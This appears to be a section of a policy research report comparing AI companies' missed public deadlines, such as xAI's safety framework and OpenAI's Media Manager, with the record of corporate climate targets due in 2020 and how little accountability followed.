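The Midas Project was watching xAI before the deadline passed. In February 2025 it compared the sixteen companies' policies with their Seoul promises and found that most, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had not kept every part, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A small organisation can do this kind of checking with few resources when a company publishes an exact date. Such an organisation couldn't have found out whether anyone at OpenAI was working on Media Manager, because that took a reporter with sources inside the company.

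A missed date can be widely reported but checked by only a few people. PetaPixel and several other outlets reported the missing Media Manager, but the inside information came from TechCrunch's interviews. Outlets that repeat a report can also repeat its mistakes. TechCrunch wrote that xAI published its draft at the Seoul summit, but the summit had taken place about nine months earlier. A dated record kept by the company would be more convenient than press coverage, though outsiders would still need to check it.

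These cases also make outside scrutiny look more effective than it probably is. They are known because somebody noticed them. If a company missed a date it had given in an interview, and no reporter or watchdog remembered it, there would be no coverage to find.

Labs did not reliably respond when outsiders pointed out a missed date. After the press reports in January 2025, OpenAI still did not say when creators could expect Media Manager. xAI did publish its framework, but more than three months after the Midas Project's post and after releasing Grok 4. Outside pressure may have helped, though xAI might have finished the document in August anyway.

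### What the misses cost

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, $7.1 billion of it after missing its date. The two rounds in 2026 were the largest fundraises in biotech that year, according to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*. Isomorphic raised this money even though investors had become warier of companies without drugs in trials. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace that AI drug developers had been pushed away from "platform promises and toward clinical specificity". Alphabet's backing and DeepMind's reputation seemed to shield Isomorphic from this pressure.

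The funding does not prove that the delay did the company no harm. Investors may have seen private results that justified waiting, or paid less for their shares than they would have if trials had begun. But any harm was too small to stop the company from raising record sums. Investors in a drug company expect delays, and they care less about losing a year than about whether the drugs eventually work.

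OpenAI and xAI faced critical headlines. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) described Media Manager as a promise OpenAI had failed to keep. That may have damaged OpenAI's standing with artists, but many of them already distrusted it. xAI's lateness did not stop it from releasing its next model. Creators and the public had the most reason to care about these dates, but they had no direct way to penalize the companies for missing them.

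California law has since given xAI a stronger reason to keep a framework in place, because failing to publish one could bring a fine as well as public criticism from a watchdog. The company's next version, xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the state began requiring large AI developers to publish such documents. Comparing this legal deadline with the voluntary one isn't quite fair, because by December xAI had an earlier framework to work from.

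## What happened to corporate climate targets due in 2020

Too few of AI companies' dated goals have come due to calculate how often the companies miss them or what usually happens when they do, and the known cases include only those that somebody noticed. Corporate climate targets provide a much larger record. About a thousand firms had voluntary targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, so researchers could start from a list of targets and check the outcome of each, even if nobody had mentioned it.

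*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), examines what happened to corporate emissions targets due in 2020. Like a dated research goal, each target specified a result and a year that the firm had chosen itself.

### Met, missed or disappeared

The researchers used data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that asks companies to report their emissions and climate goals. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* puts the sampled firms' direct emissions at 2.5 billion tons, around 5% of the annual global total. Lu, Kim and Jiang sorted the firms by what each had reported about its target, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of their working paper.

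| Outcome | Firms | Share of 1,041 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | The firm reported an outcome and had no failed target |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | The firm reported an outcome that fell short |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | The researchers found no outcome reported in 2020 or later |

Trellis accidentally swapped the first two figures, and told its readers that only 88 companies had hit their targets.

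Some of the 320 firms stopped mentioning their goals, and others postponed them. Finnair did both, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2017 the airline said it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target, but the company had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

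Counting only the firms that reported an outcome understates the miss rate. The researchers took 117 disappeared firms with targets for total emissions and compared those targets with the emissions the firms had disclosed. They found that 63% would have missed, compared with 12% of the firms that reported an outcome. Adding those roughly 74 unreported misses to the 88 reported ones brings the miss rate for the whole sample to at least 16%. It would be 35% if the other 203 disappeared firms had all missed too.

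These figures count the 633 successes as the firms reported them to CDP. Some of the targets may have been easy to meet. Richard Heede, who directs the Climate Accountability Institute, called such commitments "often modest". The pandemic also reduced travel and industrial production in 2020, which would have helped some firms. Outsiders can't check individual cases, because the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the firms whose targets disappeared.

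The sample also leaves out firms that did not report to CDP. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) uses a database built from the public reports of almost 3,000 US companies. For 2023, 58% of the companies with a target in either that database or CDP's were missing from CDP's. CDP had covered most of them in the early 2010s, so the gap was probably smaller for targets due in 2020. Firms that volunteer information to CDP may be more open than others, so the true share of targets that vanish could be higher than 31%.

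### What a miss cost

Few of the 88 firms that missed their targets drew attention to it. The researchers found no press releases about the misses. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms, and 26 of those firms acknowledged that they had not fully achieved the target. Only 16 of the 26 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve".

The press rarely reported whether companies had met their targets, and when it did, it mostly repeated what they had disclosed. In two databases of business news, Lu and colleagues found coverage of only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had already acknowledged the failure in their own reports. They found no coverage of any disappeared target, and only 14 articles about the 633 firms that met theirs. Six of those articles came from the firms' own press releases.

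The researchers then checked whether firms suffered for missing their targets. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly to the outcomes. For the firms that failed, press coverage and environmental ratings did not worsen significantly, and shareholder proposals did not increase significantly.

Only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear got coverage, and it was negative. After the articles appeared, FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares fell relative to the market, and shareholders later submitted environmental proposals to both. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, since share prices fall for many reasons. But if the pattern is real, companies were penalized for admitting failure and could avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. Lu pointed out that this silence also deprives others of useful information, because a company that explains a miss might reveal, for example,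 that it needed government support for a particular technology.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that missing a target has no effect. Jiang, Kim and Lu acknowledge in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025) that their earlier analysis of share prices used only 90 firms, which limited its power to detect an effect. The later paper covers 2,417 announcements of new targets and finds an average price change of −0.235%, with a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 90 firms the error would be about five times as large, or 0.43 points, if prices varied as much in both samples. An average fall would then have to reach about 0.8% to be statistically significant, and the researchers would detect a true fall of 0.235% less than one time in ten.

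The 2020 study is therefore good evidence against a large average penalty but weak evidence against a small one. It also can't show how investors would react if they knew about the misses, because most probably didn't. Lu and colleagues suggest that this lack of awareness may explain the lack of consequences.

### What firms gained by announcing a target

New targets got much more attention than old ones. Firms publicised their new targets, the media covered them widely, and the agencies that rate companies on environmental and social matters treated them as good news. The researchers concluded that stakeholders reward firms for setting targets but do not hold them accountable for the outcomes. This gives firms an incentive to announce impressive targets and say little when they fall due.

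The later paper qualifies this, because shareholders responded less favorably. Jiang and colleagues used an AI model to find announcements of emissions targets in news headlines from 2006 to 2023. They compared the change in each firm's share price over five days with the change predicted from the wider market's movements. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to that prediction, or $23.5 million for a company worth $10 billion. But reactions varied widely, and only 53.5% of announcements were followed by a relative fall.

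Share prices fell further when the target was more believable. The reaction was 0.6 percentage points worse for firms that had outsiders verify their emissions data than for other firms. In the paper's strictest comparison, which matched each firm with similar ones that had not announced a target, only the firms with the most negative reactions later cut their emissions per dollar of revenue significantly. Investors seem to have recognised which companies were serious about their targets and valued them lower because of the expected cost.

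The evidence on share prices is not settled. *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices* (Ko and Prakash) found little sign that joining the Science Based Targets initiative, which reviews companies' targets, affected share prices. Neither result suggests that shareholders rewarded firms for empty promises. The rewards for announcing targets came mainly from the press and rating agencies.

A firm can miss its target and still cut its emissions more than it would have without one. Whether targets change what firms do is therefore a separate question from whether firms meet them, and it matters for Anthropic's hope that public goals will act as a forcing function. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, compared firms that adopted net zero targets with similar firms that had not, before and after adoption. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts,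 although most of their estimates pointed towards a gradual decline. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, but often they began improving before the firm announced its target.

That timing suggests that some companies announce a goal when they are already moving towards it. The announcement may still help them continue, but it can't have started the change. Net zero targets are usually due around 2050, so modest effects in the first few years are unsurprising, whereas a research goal due in nine months leaves much less room for delay.

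### Measuring research and measuring emissions

Aldy and colleagues count a statement as a measurable target only if it concerns the future, identifies the type of target, specifies an amount and includes a year. Amodei's interpretability goal and OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher would not qualify because neither specifies an amount.

Emissions have a common unit, so outsiders can sometimes check whether a company met its target even if the company won't say. The researchers estimated the results of the 117 silent firms this way. Aldy and colleagues used carbon dioxide data from individual generating units to conclude that the electric utility Xcel Energy had missed targets due in 2012 and 2017, after which it pledged an 80% cut by 2030. Outsiders could not do the same for a lapsed interpretability goal, because no public data series shows how many model problems a company can detect.

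This difference makes the climate record more worrying for AI. If companies could let climate targets disappear when anyone with the data could work out the result, an AI company should find it even easier to do the same with a goal that only it can measure. Outsiders can check a few AI goals, such as xAI's safety framework.

However, a common unit helps less than it might seem to. The researchers could estimate results for only 117 of the 320 disappeared firms. Many firms set targets for emissions per unit of output or revenue, and higher prices can reduce emissions per unit of revenue without any change in pollution. Emissions reporting also lacks much of what makes financial reporting work. Lu lists agreed accounting standards, legal enforcement, and analysts and journalists who discuss the results. In 2024 the US securities regulator adopted a rule that would have required large companies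 to report progress on their targets, but suspended it immediately after legal challenges. In May 2026 it signalled that it would rescind the rule.

Research is also less predictable than cutting emissions. A utility that misses its target could often have met it by spending more on existing technology. A missed research goal is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than a missed climate target, though the unpredictability of research doesn't excuse a lab for staying silent about a miss.

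### Whether closer attention helps

Most firms in the climate study faced little press scrutiny. When Aldy and colleagues had an AI model search three leading business publications from 2005 to 2023, it found articles on the climate-related actions of only 12% of the companies in their database. Frontier AI companies are few, and reporters follow them closely. The press or a watchdog reported the missed dates for Media Manager and xAI's framework without relying on the companies to disclose them. This did not happen for any of the 88 missed climate targets.

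The climate record probably understates the consequences AI companies would face for missing their dates. If companies faced few consequences for missing climate targets because few people knew about the misses, well-known companies should face stronger ones, as FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have. But AI companies faced few consequences even after the press reported their missed dates, so attention may be necessary but not sufficient.

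Large companies under close scrutiny also weaken their climate targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* examined the world's 50 largest listed companies and found that more appeared to be weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had reworded commitments as aspirations. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* describes American companies that left targets out of their latest disclosures without clearly explaining why, so even investors have difficulty following the changes.

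Companies can disclose a change to a target and still make it hard to find, as several examples in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) show. Shell reported a weaker 2030 target in small print on page 49 of a report, though it gave the old figure for comparison. UBS disclosed on page 44 of another report that it had moved a target from 2025 to 2035, and said the target had been "replaced". Tatlow wants companies to keep old targets publicly available and to announce changes as prominently as they announced the original targets. Anthropic's log and archive already meet the first request, but a dated entry on a web page is much less prominent than the launch of a new safety policy.

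In the database that Aldy and colleagues compiled, 83% of companies with an emissions target had revised one before its due date. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious, and the rest left it about the same. A study that looks only at the final year can miss many of these revisions. So Anthropic's habit of changing its goals partway through is ordinary corporate behaviour.

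### Who wants the target met

A company that cuts its emissions pays most of the cost, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Safety goals are similar. If Anthropic learned to detect deception reliably, everyone exposed to advanced AI would gain, but Anthropic would pay for the staff and computing power. The climate evidence is most relevant to such goals, where a company may earn praise for the announcement and have a financial reason to do less afterwards.

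The incentives behind OpenAI's capability goals are different. An automated researcher could make the company a great deal of money, so investors have their own reasons to want it on time, and OpenAI would probably keep working towards it even if the public forgot the date. The climate record is therefore weak evidence of whether a company will pursue such a goal. It is more useful as a warning that any safety conditions attached to the goal, which cost money, could easily be dropped.

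A company can use pay to make its managers care about a goal that its shareholders don't care about. Jiang and colleagues found that, among firms whose share price fell when they announced a target, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social measures went on to cut their emissions intensity significantly. Firms that choose such pay schemes may have been more committed from the start, so the link may not be causal. The finding still fits Karnofsky's expectation that a nonbinding goal can work through performance reviews, and it suggests that outsiders could ask an AI company whose pay depends on meeting the date.
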